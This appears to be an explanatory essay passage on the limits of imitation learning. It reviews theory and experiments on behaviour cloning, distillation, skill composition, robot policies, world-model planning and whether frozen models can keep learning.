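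The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's policy is stable in its own world but would be unstable in the other, and the learner can't work out from the recordings which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would imitate neither demonstrator well. Any attempt to imitate well will make one of the two worlds unstable.

Instability turns tiny errors into large ones. If each correction is slightly wrong and leaves a deviation 10% larger, an error of one millimetre grows to almost 14 metres after 100 steps. The same error would shrink until it was invisible if each correction left the deviation 10% smaller.

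Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one such difficult system. It would have settled down by itself, so the copies ended up doing worse than a controller that sent no commands. Exponential growth in errors is a worst case, though, and they proved that plain cloning works when the demonstrations are varied enough. For systems that are unstable when left alone, such as a pole balanced on end, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth.

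Engineers had already found ways around the problem, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explained why two of them work. In action chunking, the robot chooses a sequence of actions and carries it out before reacting to anything new. In a stable system, this gives errors time to fade. If a deviation shrinks by 20% per step, only 11% of it is left after a chunk of ten steps. Even if the robot then overreacts and makes the deviation five times larger, it is only about half its original size.

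Many robot arms have this kind of stability built in. The policy sets a target position for the hand, and a fast, simple controller keeps moving the hand towards it.

When a system isn't stable by itself, the demonstrations have to change. The second method adds random disturbances to the demonstrator's actions and records how the demonstrator responds, as developers of driving systems also do. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved that this prevents errors from growing exponentially, as long as the system is stable when the demonstrator controls it. The disturbances push the system in the directions in which a copy's mistakes would grow. In a simulated running task, enough random noise worked about as well as methods like DAgger, which involve repeated queries to the demonstrator. In a harder task with a humanoid body, adding noise was more reliable, because the other methods could waste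 queries on situations that a bad early policy got into.

### Why practice with a teacher still helps

Foster's theorem makes it hard to explain why developers of language models bother with on-policy distillation, the further step that DeepSeek uses. Like DAgger, it gives a student model a teacher's advice on the student's own attempts. Training lowers the average, over the student's answers, of

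log p(student gives this answer) − log p(teacher gives this answer).

The student becomes less likely to give answers that it had been giving much more often than the teacher would. Developers often find that this training works better than fine-tuning on the teacher's recorded answers, even though Foster and colleagues proved that recorded answers should be enough when the student can represent the teacher.

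Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, suspected that the student usually can't reproduce its teacher's behaviour. They first set up a case where it could, by training a base model with reinforcement learning and using the result to teach the same base model. On arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, fine-tuning on the teacher's answers was enough for the student to match the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. But when the student learned grade-school problems from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, fine-tuning left it well short of its teacher.

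Compounding error can't be the only reason imitation fails, because a misspecified student, one that can't reproduce everything its teacher does, can provably have trouble even on a task with one step. Suppose a teacher solves 99% of problems with a trick the student can't learn and 1% with a simple method it can. In 1,000 recorded solutions, the student sees the simple method about ten times and spends most of its training on the trick. If the student makes its own attempts, it will sometimes find the simple method, and the teacher will give that a higher probability than a wrong answer. The student can then improve without ever learning the trick. This works only if the teacher's probabilities favour good answers among the ones the student can produce.

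Another explanation is that teachers make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a teacher whose actions are sometimes replaced by noise, and a student that tries to perform as well as the teacher would without it. If noise hits 20% of steps, only about one demonstration in 1,000 gets through 31 steps untouched. They proved that the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the student knows exactly what the noise is like. If the student can get the teacher's advice on its own attempts, the number grows only about as fast as the square of the length, because a bad piece of advice then affects one step and not the rest of the attempt.

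Their experimental results were consistent with this. On-policy distillation did about as well as cloning when the teacher was clean and much better when the teacher was noisy, both in adding 31 numbers and on grade-school problems.

The two groups disagree about an important case, in which teacher and student have the same design and the teacher has merely had reinforcement learning. Sriraman and colleagues set out to explain why on-policy distillation does better even in this case, but it made no difference in the experiments by Zhang, Gai and colleagues. Both could be right if the teachers in those experiments made few random mistakes.

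Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, studied how much of the demonstrator a learner has to represent. A driver might choose between two equally fast roads according to some complicated habit. A network has to learn that habit to copy the driver's policy, but to do as well as the driver it only has to learn that both roads are equally good, which is part of the driver's value function.

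Viano and colleagues designed an algorithm that needs to represent only the value function, provided that it can query the demonstrator in the situations it reaches. They also proved that recordings alone can't give this advantage in general. In simulated control tasks, their method outperformed both cloning and DAgger, by the most when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's.

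Misspecification is probably normal when the demonstrator is a person. A driver hears a siren that the car's cameras miss, and a scientist remembers an experiment that the paper leaves out. More recordings won't supply information that the learner can't perceive. Advice on the learner's own attempts can help it find a method that works with the information it has, but a person can advise on only a tiny fraction of the attempts that a teacher model could score.

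### Beyond the demonstrator's task

All of these theorems compare a learner with its demonstrator on the task the demonstrator performed, with starting situations drawn in the same way. Someone who cloned a London taxi driver under ideal conditions would have a guarantee about journeys in London but not in Paris, even if the driver could drive well there too. Questioning the demonstrator doesn't change this, since the questions would also be about situations in London.

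There is a little evidence about performance outside the original task. Zhang, Gai and colleagues also tested their students on altered versions of the arithmetic puzzle. The student that had cloned a teacher trained from the same base model did almost as well as the teacher, while a student fine-tuned on correct solutions from another source did much worse. In the card-game experiments by Chu and colleagues, further imitation made a model worse when the rules changed. Together, these results suggest that the choice of demonstrator matters as well as the method. But the cloned teacher had learned through reinforcement learning, and its student may simply have inherited the ability to cope with altered puzzles.

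## Whether many narrow skills add up to new ones

A London taxi driver would manage in Paris by combining skills learned separately, such as reading a map, recognising a one-way street and watching for cyclists. An imitator of the driver with enough narrow skills might manage in the same way, even if its guarantee covers only London. An open-ended job would require it to combine skills like this, because no collection of demonstrations can include every task the job might bring.

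### What would the person do here?

Paul Christiano doesn't think imitation puts a system at a special disadvantage in an unfamiliar domain. A reinforcement learner there has to work out which actions will earn reward, while an imitator has to work out what the person it imitates would do or approve of. Christiano thinks these problems are about equally hard and that developers could use the same algorithms for both.

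Christiano was answering a commenter who had divided up the work of a warehouse. Robots already carry crates to workers, and the commenter thought imitation would suit the job of picking one item out of a crate. Reorganising the whole warehouse to make both jobs cheaper takes modelling, calculation and some creativity, which the commenter didn't expect from a system that interpolates between examples. Christiano replied that a system can use modelling and calculation to predict an expert's choice just as it can use them to earn a reward.

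This argument seems right about the first attempt. After that, the reinforcement learner gets a reward based on how good its guess was, while the imitator learns nothing more unless someone supplies another demonstration. Only experiments can show whether either learner would do well.

Whether narrow skills add up to new ones depends on what is new about the task. In the position paper *Beyond Mimicry*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026) argue that today's imitation learners mostly memorise, and that average success rates hide this. Two block-stacking robots might have the same average even if one handles new colours but fails at taller towers and the other does the reverse. Gavenski and his co-authors propose measuring how much a task can differ from the training examples before the success rate drops below a chosen level.

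In a new setting, the task is the same but the room, the object or the lighting is different. For the block-stacking robot, this might mean stacking a green block. A new combination requires familiar skills in an arrangement that no demonstration showed, such as building a taller tower. A wholly new skill requires a movement or method that is missing from the demonstrations, such as balancing a block on its corner.

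### Too many combinations to memorise

Suppose that writing draws on 1,000 basic skills, such as using a metaphor or making it clear whom a pronoun refers to. The number of ways to choose four of them is

1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 / 24 ≈ 41 billion,

and for five it is about 8 trillion. Writers use some combinations constantly and others almost never, so even an enormous collection of text will lack many of them. A model that can handle most combinations must therefore have learned something more general than a list.

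Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, explain how next-token prediction could produce this ability. They assume that each passage requires k skills, picked at random, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood it. The sentence about the parade permit, which Dennett quoted from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, would be one such passage. A person knows who "they" are, so a model evenly split between the committee and the marchers has an avoidable loss of log 2, about 0.69. Arora and Goyal call avoidable loss "excess" and assume that it closely tracks the model's mistakes in understanding.

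They then borrow a formula that other researchers had fitted to real training runs:

loss = 1.61 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.61 is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, because people could always have written something else. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss is 1.86. Making both ten times as large reduces the loss only to 1.73, but the avoidable part falls from 0.25 to 0.12, so the larger model should make about half as many mistakes.

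Suppose the smaller model misunderstands 10% of passages and the larger one 5%. If someone joins the larger model's passages two at a time, at most 10% of the joined passages contain a mistake. Each joined passage uses 2k random skills, which is the same as k random pairs. The theory's guarantee for the smaller model on single skills therefore also applies to the larger model on pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four.

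The guarantee covers only most combinations of skills. For example, the error rate might be at most 16% on at least 80% of them, with no limit on the rest. The guarantee also depends heavily on the assumption that text mixes skills at random, so that any missing combination is missing by chance. In real writing, some are missing for a reason. Papers, for instance, rarely record how researchers caught their own mistakes. Arora and Goyal say that their measure of competence doesn't cover a change in the kind of text. Their theory makes it plausible that a model can learn combinations that happened not to come up, but it doesn't show that the model can enter a new domain.

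### Teaching models to combine skills

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) built a test from this idea in *Skill-Mix*. They chose 101 language skills, each with a Wikipedia entry or listing, and 100 fairly uncommon topics. The tester picks a topic and several skills at random, then asks the model for a few sentences on the topic that use all the skills. One request was for a passage about duelling that used a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duellist whose victory was "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". Its answer was one sentence too long, but it corrected this when asked to check. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to answer a request with four skills.

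GPT-4 did reasonably well at combining five skills, while three were too many for most other models. Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of its correct five-skill answers used combinations of skills and topic that weren't in its training text. Their reasoning was that if 11% of the possible requests matched something in the training text, a model that could only repeat what it had seen would score at most 11%. If a model scores 16.5%, then, at least a third of its correct answers must be new. The 11% is a later estimate for a version of the test without the most common skills, and it assumes 2 trillion training tokens, though GPT-4 may have had more. GPT-4 had also learned from people's ratings after next-token prediction, so its score doesn't measure the effect of imitation alone.

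Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, came closer to doing so. They fine-tuned two small chat models that were poor at the test to imitate about 14,000 short texts by GPT-4, all of which had earned full marks. The texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The main test then asked the models to combine skills they had practised only one at a time, from other groups such as logic, common sense and physical knowledge. A score counts the requests for which at least one of three attempts earned full marks.

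| Model and skills to combine | Before fine-tuning | After texts with one skill | After texts with one to three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, three skills | 4% | 5% | 37% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, four skills | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, five skills | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B, three skills | 8% | 20% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B, four skills | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B, five skills | 1% | 4% | 13% |

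The models improved at combining four and five skills, although no fine-tuning text combined more than three. They also improved at combining skills they had never seen combined. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models had learned combining as a skill in itself. The middle column shows that better knowledge of the separate skills helped little, so it can't explain much of the gain. GPT-4 marked the answers and might have favoured models that copied it, but the pattern was the same when a Claude model did the marking.

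These scores are still low. After fine-tuning, Mistral could show a single skill 97% of the time. If combining four skills only required getting each one right, it would succeed about 89% of the time, but it succeeded only 26% of the time, even with three tries. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the skills are closely related. Using a metaphor in a logical argument is a smaller step than using chemistry to settle a question in history.

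### When nobody says which skills to use

Ma and Anand reported a less encouraging result in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (November 2026). They gave a model, Qwen3-8B, three examples of a grid of coloured cells before and after a change, and it had to write a program that made the same change. The programming language has 119 operations, and a two-step program might rotate the grid and then recolour it. Before fine-tuning, the model couldn't do the task at all. They trained it to imitate 450 one-step programs and various numbers of two-step ones, then counted a new problem as solved if any of 64 attempts was right.

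With only one-step examples, the model solved almost no two-step problems. A hundred two-step examples raised the share it solved to 18%, and 250 raised it to 34%. However, the examples had to require both steps. Flipping a grid left to right and then top to bottom, for instance, gives the same result as a single half-turn. When the training programs had shortcuts like this, the model solved 1% or fewer of the test problems. Demonstrations that appear to combine skills can therefore teach a model little or nothing about combining them.

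The ability barely extended to longer programs. After 250 two-step examples, the model solved 2.2% of three-step problems. The result probably differs from Zhao's partly because Zhao's models were told which skills to use, while Ma and Anand's model had to find them. The 119 operations form about 14,000 ordered pairs and 1.7 million ordered triples, though many may make no sense. Most open-ended work is more like the grid problems, because it doesn't come with a list of the required skills.

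Reinforcement learning produced no two-step solutions in a model that had imitated only one-step programs. In a model whose training included two-step programs, it raised the share of two-step problems solved within 64 attempts by 2 percentage points, but this gain had disappeared by 512 attempts. It didn't help with three-step problems.

In other experiments, practice helped more, provided the model had seen some combinations first. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried chains of problems in their invented arithmetic. Reinforcement learning extended the ability to chains of three to five when the demonstrations included chains of two, but achieved nothing when they covered the same skills only separately. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practised on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second needed the answer to the first. An 8-billion-parameter model then solved 74% of chains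 of three, compared with 46% after practice on ordinary problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that practising skills separately isn't enough to learn to combine them.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that their result conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it had only learned separately. How the skills are combined may also matter. In the number puzzle used in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, models learned to split a problem into two similar halves before they could manage long, lopsided chains, and they remained unreliable on some lopsided arrangements.

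On balance, a model seems to need some experience of combining skills, from demonstrations or practice, before it combines them in new ways. This is less of a problem for large language models than for these small ones, because ordinary text is full of such combinations. It may be a serious problem for robots, whose demonstrations often show one task at a time.

### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

Robots offer a clearer test of imitation than chatbots do, because many developers still train robot policies mainly on demonstrations. They do so because real-world attempts take time, equipment and human effort, and a failure may damage something, as Gao and colleagues point out in their survey.

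*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that imitation carries over to new settings. The researchers collected over 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and varied how many rooms and objects these covered. Each time the number of training rooms and objects doubled, the policy's shortfall from a perfect score in new rooms with new objects fell by roughly the same factor. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations in the same room with the same object hardly helped. In one afternoon, four people could collect enough varied data for the robot to reach about 90% success on two tasks in places it had never been.

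This is a strong result for imitation, since the training used no reward. But each policy learned a single task, and only the location and the objects changed.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence built a broader system, *π0.5* (2025). It is a generalist policy, meaning one network that follows written instructions for many tasks. It started as a model trained on images and text from the web, then learned to imitate demonstrations by many kinds of robot. Only about 400 hours of the data showed mobile robots doing housework. In homes outside the training data, a robot using it could put dishes in a sink or tidy a bedroom. With about 100 homes in its training data, it did about as well in a new home as a version that had trained in that home. It still made mistakes, and the chores were of a familiar kind.

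In November 2025 the company described a successor that also learns from practice, using people's corrections and a value function that scores the robot's own attempts. On some of its hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this training more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains were in speed and reliability at tasks the robot had practised, so they are little evidence of whether it could do new ones.

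Companies usually choose which robot videos to release, so careful comparisons are valuable. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) compared policies trained on nearly 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks with policies trained from scratch on one task. The people running the 1,800 real-world trials didn't know which policy was controlling the robot. When fine-tuned on a new task, the multitask policies needed only a third to a fifth as many demonstrations to match the single-task ones, and conditions that differed from the training data affected them less. Without fine-tuning, their advantage was inconsistent. Training on many narrow skills therefore reduced the number of demonstrations needed to teach a new one, but didn't remove the need for them.

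### A harder test for generalist policies

*HUMANO* (2026), a benchmark from the Symbiosis Robotics Team, covers 100 tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, which has to walk, crouch and carry as well as grasp. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset recorded 50 demonstrations of each task. The team tested six policies under the usual conditions and under seven kinds of shift, such as different lighting, extra objects, a tilted camera or a reworded instruction. The first three policies in the table are conventional imitation learners, and the others are generalist policies pretrained on other data.

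| Policy | Success under usual conditions | Average success under shifts | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 4.6% | 2.5% | 54% |
| Flow Matching | 9.2% | 5.7% | 62% |
| ACT | 11.2% | 5.4% | 48% |
| Ψ0 | 15.2% | 9.6% | 63% |
| π0.5 | 23.9% | 17.8% | 74% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 28.5% | 20.0% | 70% |

The conventional policies failed about nine times in ten before anything changed, so the shifts explain little of their weakness, even though the third column makes them look fragile. The two best generalist policies succeeded far more often in both conditions and kept a larger share of that success after the shifts, though a policy that fails 80% of the time isn't close to general competence at housework.

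Some shifts hurt performance much more than others. The six policies averaged about 15% under the usual conditions and stayed near that level with a new background or a reworded instruction. The average fell to 6% when the camera pointed in a slightly different direction and to 4% when the picture was blurred. A person would barely notice a small change in camera angle, so human judgment of how far a scene is from the training examples is evidently a poor guide to how much a policy's performance will drop.

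Learning many tasks together could also make a policy worse. GR00T averaged 21.6% when trained on ten basic tasks at once, compared with 40.4% for separate copies that each learned one. Training first on all 100 tasks and then briefly on the basic ten gave 54.4%. This fits Toyota's finding that broad experience helps after some narrow fine-tuning. The same brief fine-tuning after training on a different humanoid dataset reached only 16.4%, so broad training alone isn't enough.

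The team also tested GR00T on three tasks that were missing from the demonstrations, with 25 trials of each. It closed a drawer 84% of the time, picked up a pear 8% of the time, and never stood a fallen bottle upright. Closing a drawer is mostly reaching and pushing, which the demonstrations covered. The pear result is harder to interpret, because the version trained on the ten basic tasks picked up an apple in only 16% of trials. For the bottle task, GR00T had to grasp the bottle, turn it and set it down so that it stayed up, and what it had learned about grasping and placing was not enough.

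### Knowing what an action will do

Some researchers think the remedy is to learn how the world responds to actions, and then plan. Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, compare this approach with imitation mathematically. Their theorem concerns tasks that share the same physics but have different goals. One learner copies an expert on each task. The other explores without ever seeing an expert, learns what each action leads to, and plans for whatever goal it is given.

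For the learner that copies, there are cases in which the average shortfall from the best possible reward is at least of the order of

H × S × C / K,

up to a maximum of H. Here H is the number of steps in a task, S the number of possible situations, C the number of tasks and K the total number of demonstrations. With ten times as many tasks, the imitator needs ten times as many demonstrations. The planner's shortfall shrinks with the square root of its number of training episodes and doesn't depend on the number of tasks. Finding out that a pushed cup slides is useful for every task that involves a cup, while a demonstration of washing a cup may say nothing about how to stack one.

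Under the theorem, planning beats imitation only when the number of tasks exceeds roughly H⁴ × S × A / ε, where H is the number of steps in a task, S the number of situations, A the number of possible actions and ε the acceptable shortfall. For tasks of 10 steps with 100 situations, 10 actions and an acceptable shortfall of 0.1, that is about 100 million tasks, ignoring constant factors. The theorem also assumes that the planner can tell whether it has achieved any new goal. If it has to learn each goal separately, it has no advantage over the imitator.

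The result for imitation is also a worst case, in which learning one task doesn't help with another. Real tasks overlap, as Toyota's savings show. Zhang and colleagues prove a second theorem in which both learners can transfer knowledge between related tasks. In one example, the best action switches back and forth many times as the task gradually changes, and a policy that scores actions with too simple a formula can't reproduce the switches, however many demonstrations it has. The planner avoids this problem because it works out the best action when it needs it. A large network can represent far more complicated rules than those in the theorem, so the theorem gives a reason to expect difficulty but doesn't prove that generalist policies must fail.

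The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, proposes a movement based on the scene. A world model, here a network that generates video, predicts what the cameras would show if the robot made that movement. Gemini checks the prediction and corrects the plan, for instance by raising the robot's hand so that a can will clear the rim of a basket. The system then compares a few similar movements in the same way and carries out the best one.

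| System | Two known tasks in a row | Known task, objects moved | New task | New task, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 9.6% | 1.7% | 10% | 0% |
| Same planner without predicted video | 42% | 37.7% | 40% | 10% |
| Full system | 72% | 82% | 78% | 65% |

The first column shows the simplest test of a new combination, and pure imitation did badly on it. π0.5 would often finish the first task and then almost stop moving. Its demonstrations had shown each task separately, so none included the movement from the end of one to the start of the other. When the objects had moved, it tended to reach for where they used to be. The second result also qualifies what Physical Intelligence found in new homes, because this version had learned from only one arrangement of the objects, which Lin and colleagues would have expected to cause trouble.

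Learning the physics accounts for only part of the improvement. In the first column, Gemini's planning without predicted video closed about half the gap between π0.5 and the full system, but on the real robot nearly all of the gain came from predicting outcomes. The full system still uses imitation where it works well. For the moved objects, a policy trained on five demonstrations per task did the grasping, after the planner had moved the hand to where a grasp was likely to succeed.

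There were no demonstrations for the new tasks. The world model learned from 50 exploratory attempts in simulation and, on the real robot, from ten attempts that had all failed. π0.5 was fine-tuned on the same attempts, which were poor examples to imitate. This illustrates Sutton's distinction, since a failed attempt is still good evidence of what happens even though it is a bad example of what to do. Human recordings may still be useful for learning physics, because the world model had also trained on demonstrations, some with random disturbances added.

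Even these "new" tasks, putting a can in its place or stacking one cube on another, combine moving, rotating, grasping and releasing, which the system could do from the start. They show that planning can find new combinations without a demonstration, but they don't involve a new basic skill.

### When the demonstrator can't do it either

Imitation seems unable to begin if nobody can perform the task. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) studied three tasks of this kind in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, using a two-armed robot that a person controls through a virtual-reality headset. The robot had to carry a plate of eight small tomatoes, pass a marker from one hand to the other and stand it on end, and pour wine into a glass. People do all three easily with their own hands, but operators using the headset succeeded in only one of ten attempts at the marker task and none of ten at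 each of the others.

Song and colleagues had a coding agent write software that filters the operator's commands. For example, when the robot is carrying the plate, the software keeps both grippers at the same height regardless of how the operator's hands move. The agent then studied recordings of successes and failures and revised its code. In one round, nine out of ten markers stood upright but fell over as the gripper let go, so the agent added a slow release in which the hand could only move straight up.

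| Task | Operator alone | Operator with final filter | Trained policy with filter | Same policy without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying tomatoes | 0% | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Standing a marker | 10% | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Pouring wine | 0% | 90% | 60% | 40% |

Each score comes from ten trials, so a score of 70% is compatible with a true success rate of about 40% to 89%. The jump from almost no successes to 70% is still too large to be luck.

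The policy learned purely by imitation. Its training data included failed attempts, which generally helped as long as the filter stayed on. But the new ability came from the agent, which found the missing parts of the skill by looking at what went wrong and changing the code. This is closer to trial and error than to copying. The policy then imitated a person and a program working together, and it did not do better than they had on any of the three tasks.

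## Whether a trained imitator can go on learning

The policy that carried the tomatoes stopped changing when its training ended, while the coding agent could still study the latest failure and revise its filter. People keep learning at work for decades, and an imitator would need to do something similar in any job that outgrows its training data. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for gaining lasting knowledge and skill after the main training has ended. Sutton complained that language models lack it because their weights stay fixed once people are using them. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that training a model to imitate a learner won't provide it.

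### Imitating someone who is still learning

Byrnes points out that twenty years in a career change a person's brain, and that later changes build on earlier ones. He thinks no collection of notes could turn a 15-year-old into the expert she might be at 35. A reinforcement learner such as AlphaGo Zero improves in a comparable way, because each round of training permanently changes its weights.

Byrnes gives the example of a transformer trained to imitate a learner like this, DeepMind's deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned Atari games by estimating how much reward each move would lead to. The Q-network starts Breakout with random weights and improves over a million steps, and the transformer is trained to predict its moves. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes doesn't expect the transformer to keep improving over the next ten million moves until it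 plays far better than any play in its training data.

The Q-network learned through millions of updates to its weights. The transformer's weights are frozen, so it can change only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing its input. To continue the Q-network's progress, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those updates with activations alone.

Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator could do this. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible program, would eventually find the Q-network's learning program and could run it forward. But it needs an infinitely powerful computer. Training a real transformer can only find whichever of its possible weights best match the training data. Byrnes thinks no practical setting of those weights would contain a different large learning algorithm, with its own network and update rule. The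 only practical way to find out what millions of updates produce is to carry them out, and a system that does that is no longer learning by imitation.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. If Joe spends a month learning category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, a language model can imitate Joe before the month and Joe after it. Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that would carry over to someone spending years building a field that is missing from the training data.

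He doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence, and he leaves open how much leading models owe to imitation. He thinks future models might reproduce what a country of brilliant people could do in a minute, but not what they could do if sealed off for a century. He also allows that a system that keeps retraining a language model might work, but he would credit the learning to the retraining program. In the discussion that followed, he extended his claim to models trained with rewards, as long as their weights stay fixed during use.

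### A textbook on an unknown subject

Byrnes often illustrates the point with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. In the example, a language model is trained on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. The model is then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can take in at once, and asked hard questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes firmly predicts that it would fail.

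His reason is that the ideas depend on one another. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, and most sentences in such a book connect one unfamiliar idea to another. A student might need months with the book, but her brain changes as she works, so pages that made no sense at first gradually become clear. The model's weights stay the same from page to page. It could take notes, but Byrnes thinks it would understand them no better than the textbook.

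### Layers and notes

The argument depends on how a transformer computes. The model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use the results of lower layers for that token and earlier ones. So if the model first works something out at layer 60, only the layers above can use it, even when the model reads later tokens.

This limits serial depth, the number of steps that can each depend on the one before. If each new idea takes ten layers to work out from the ideas before it, a network with 100 layers can follow a chain of at most ten ideas in one pass, however many textbooks are in its context.

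A commenter replied that writing removes this limit. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, carrying some information from the top layer to the bottom. With 100 layers and 10,000 written tokens, the computation can run through up to a million layers in sequence. The model could write down what a matrix is in terms that suit it. Its lower layers could then build a useful representation of the idea from that explanation, and the model could use this representation when processing later tokens, much as it uses its weights.

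Byrnes answered that good textbooks already contain such explanations. The model's notes only make the textbook longer, and the model still has just one pass at each new token to make sense of it all. He doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that has never encountered linear algebra.

The reply seems right that the number of layers doesn't limit the total amount of thinking. Notes can clearly make an idea quick enough to pick up again when the intermediate result is compact, like the running totals in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, but a new concept may be harder to write down. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, while the internal state behind it can be thousands of numbers. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ARC's games with only its notes than when its hidden reasoning was also preserved, which suggests that notes can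 leave out a good deal.

The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning and that next-token prediction may not produce it. Reinforcement learning might produce it by rewarding a model for writing explanations that the model could later use, though the commenter expected this to be inefficient.

Much valuable work may not need deep new concepts. The same commenter thought that AI research, for instance, still has plenty of easy improvements that need only the statistics and computer science models have already learned. Byrnes thinks this is also why the weakness rarely shows. In his view, a person who had read two billion lines of code could do a day's programming by recombining familiar ideas, without learning anything.

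The Riemann proof, published eight months later, makes it hard to argue that recombining known ideas can't lead far. A proof that long also depends on a huge number of recorded intermediate results. But Alpöge guided the approach and Lean checked the steps, so we can't tell from the proof whether a model on its own could build a new field and then work fluently within it.

Another commenter pointed out that the depth limit comes from the transformer's design, so it would apply to a frozen transformer however developers had trained it. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state forward from step to step, has no such limit. One reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate a simple learning algorithm over 50 steps and found that it went on learning until the 100th step. Byrnes accepts that a large enough state could in principle imitate another network's changing weights, but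 he doubts that training would ever find such a solution at a useful scale.

### Learning from examples in the context window

Language models can learn some things without changing their weights. If a prompt gives three examples of an unfamiliar task, the model often does a fourth correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed how it can resemble ordinary training.

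Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. Take a model with a single weight W that predicts y = Wx, and give it the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). With W starting at zero, one step of gradient descent sets

W = s × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 10s,

where s controls the size of the step. At s = 0.1, W becomes 1, and the prediction for x = 3 is 3. The correct answer is 6.

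A transformer's attention mechanism can produce the same number without changing any weights. It compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the earlier answers in proportion to how well the inputs match:

prediction = s × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 30s = 3.

Each additional layer can perform another step. In this example, each step halves the remaining error, so the prediction is 4.5 after two layers, 5.25 after three and 5.994 after ten.

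Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified form of attention can exactly match one step of gradient descent. They then trained small networks, with no reward, to predict answers to thousands of made-up problems of this kind, and found that a trained layer behaved almost identically to a gradient step. Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps because they had also learned to transform the data to speed up the descent.

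This is good evidence that a model trained only to predict can acquire a learning procedure. It also supports Byrnes's point about depth, since a network with 100 layers can take roughly 100 steps in a pass, while the Q-network had a million. But the problems were far simpler than language, and von Oswald and colleagues expect their result to explain only part of how large models learn from context.

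### What Algorithm Distillation learned

The closest real test of Byrnes's example predates his argument. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained reinforcement learners on many separate tasks and saved each learner's history, from clumsy early attempts to skilled play. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from the preceding history, using the log loss of behaviour cloning. Because a learner's actions improve over its history, a model that predicts them well should have to predict the improvement too.

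In one task, called Dark Room, the agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and has 20 steps to find an invisible goal, which stays in the same place across episodes. With its weights frozen, the transformer explored, found the test goals, and improved over successive episodes. It did the same in a harder version where it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of that version's 6,561 possible arrangements. A transformer trained only on expert play failed to learn in most of the tasks.

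The copy also needed fewer episodes to improve than the algorithm it had copied. One reason is that the original learned from many players at once, so each player's own history showed more progress per episode than the original made per episode of total play. Laskin and colleagues sped up the copy further by training it on only every tenth episode, so that it learned to improve in bigger jumps. But the original ended up slightly better than the copy.

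Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, disputed many readers' conclusion that the transformer had learned a general method of reinforcement learning in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*. Dark Room has only 81 possible goals, and a single successful episode reveals the goal. The transformer could therefore do well by following a simple rule of returning to wherever the last reward was, and wandering if there hasn't been one. The failure of the transformer trained on experts fits this explanation, because experts always reach the goal and so their records contain no examples of what to do after an episode without reward.

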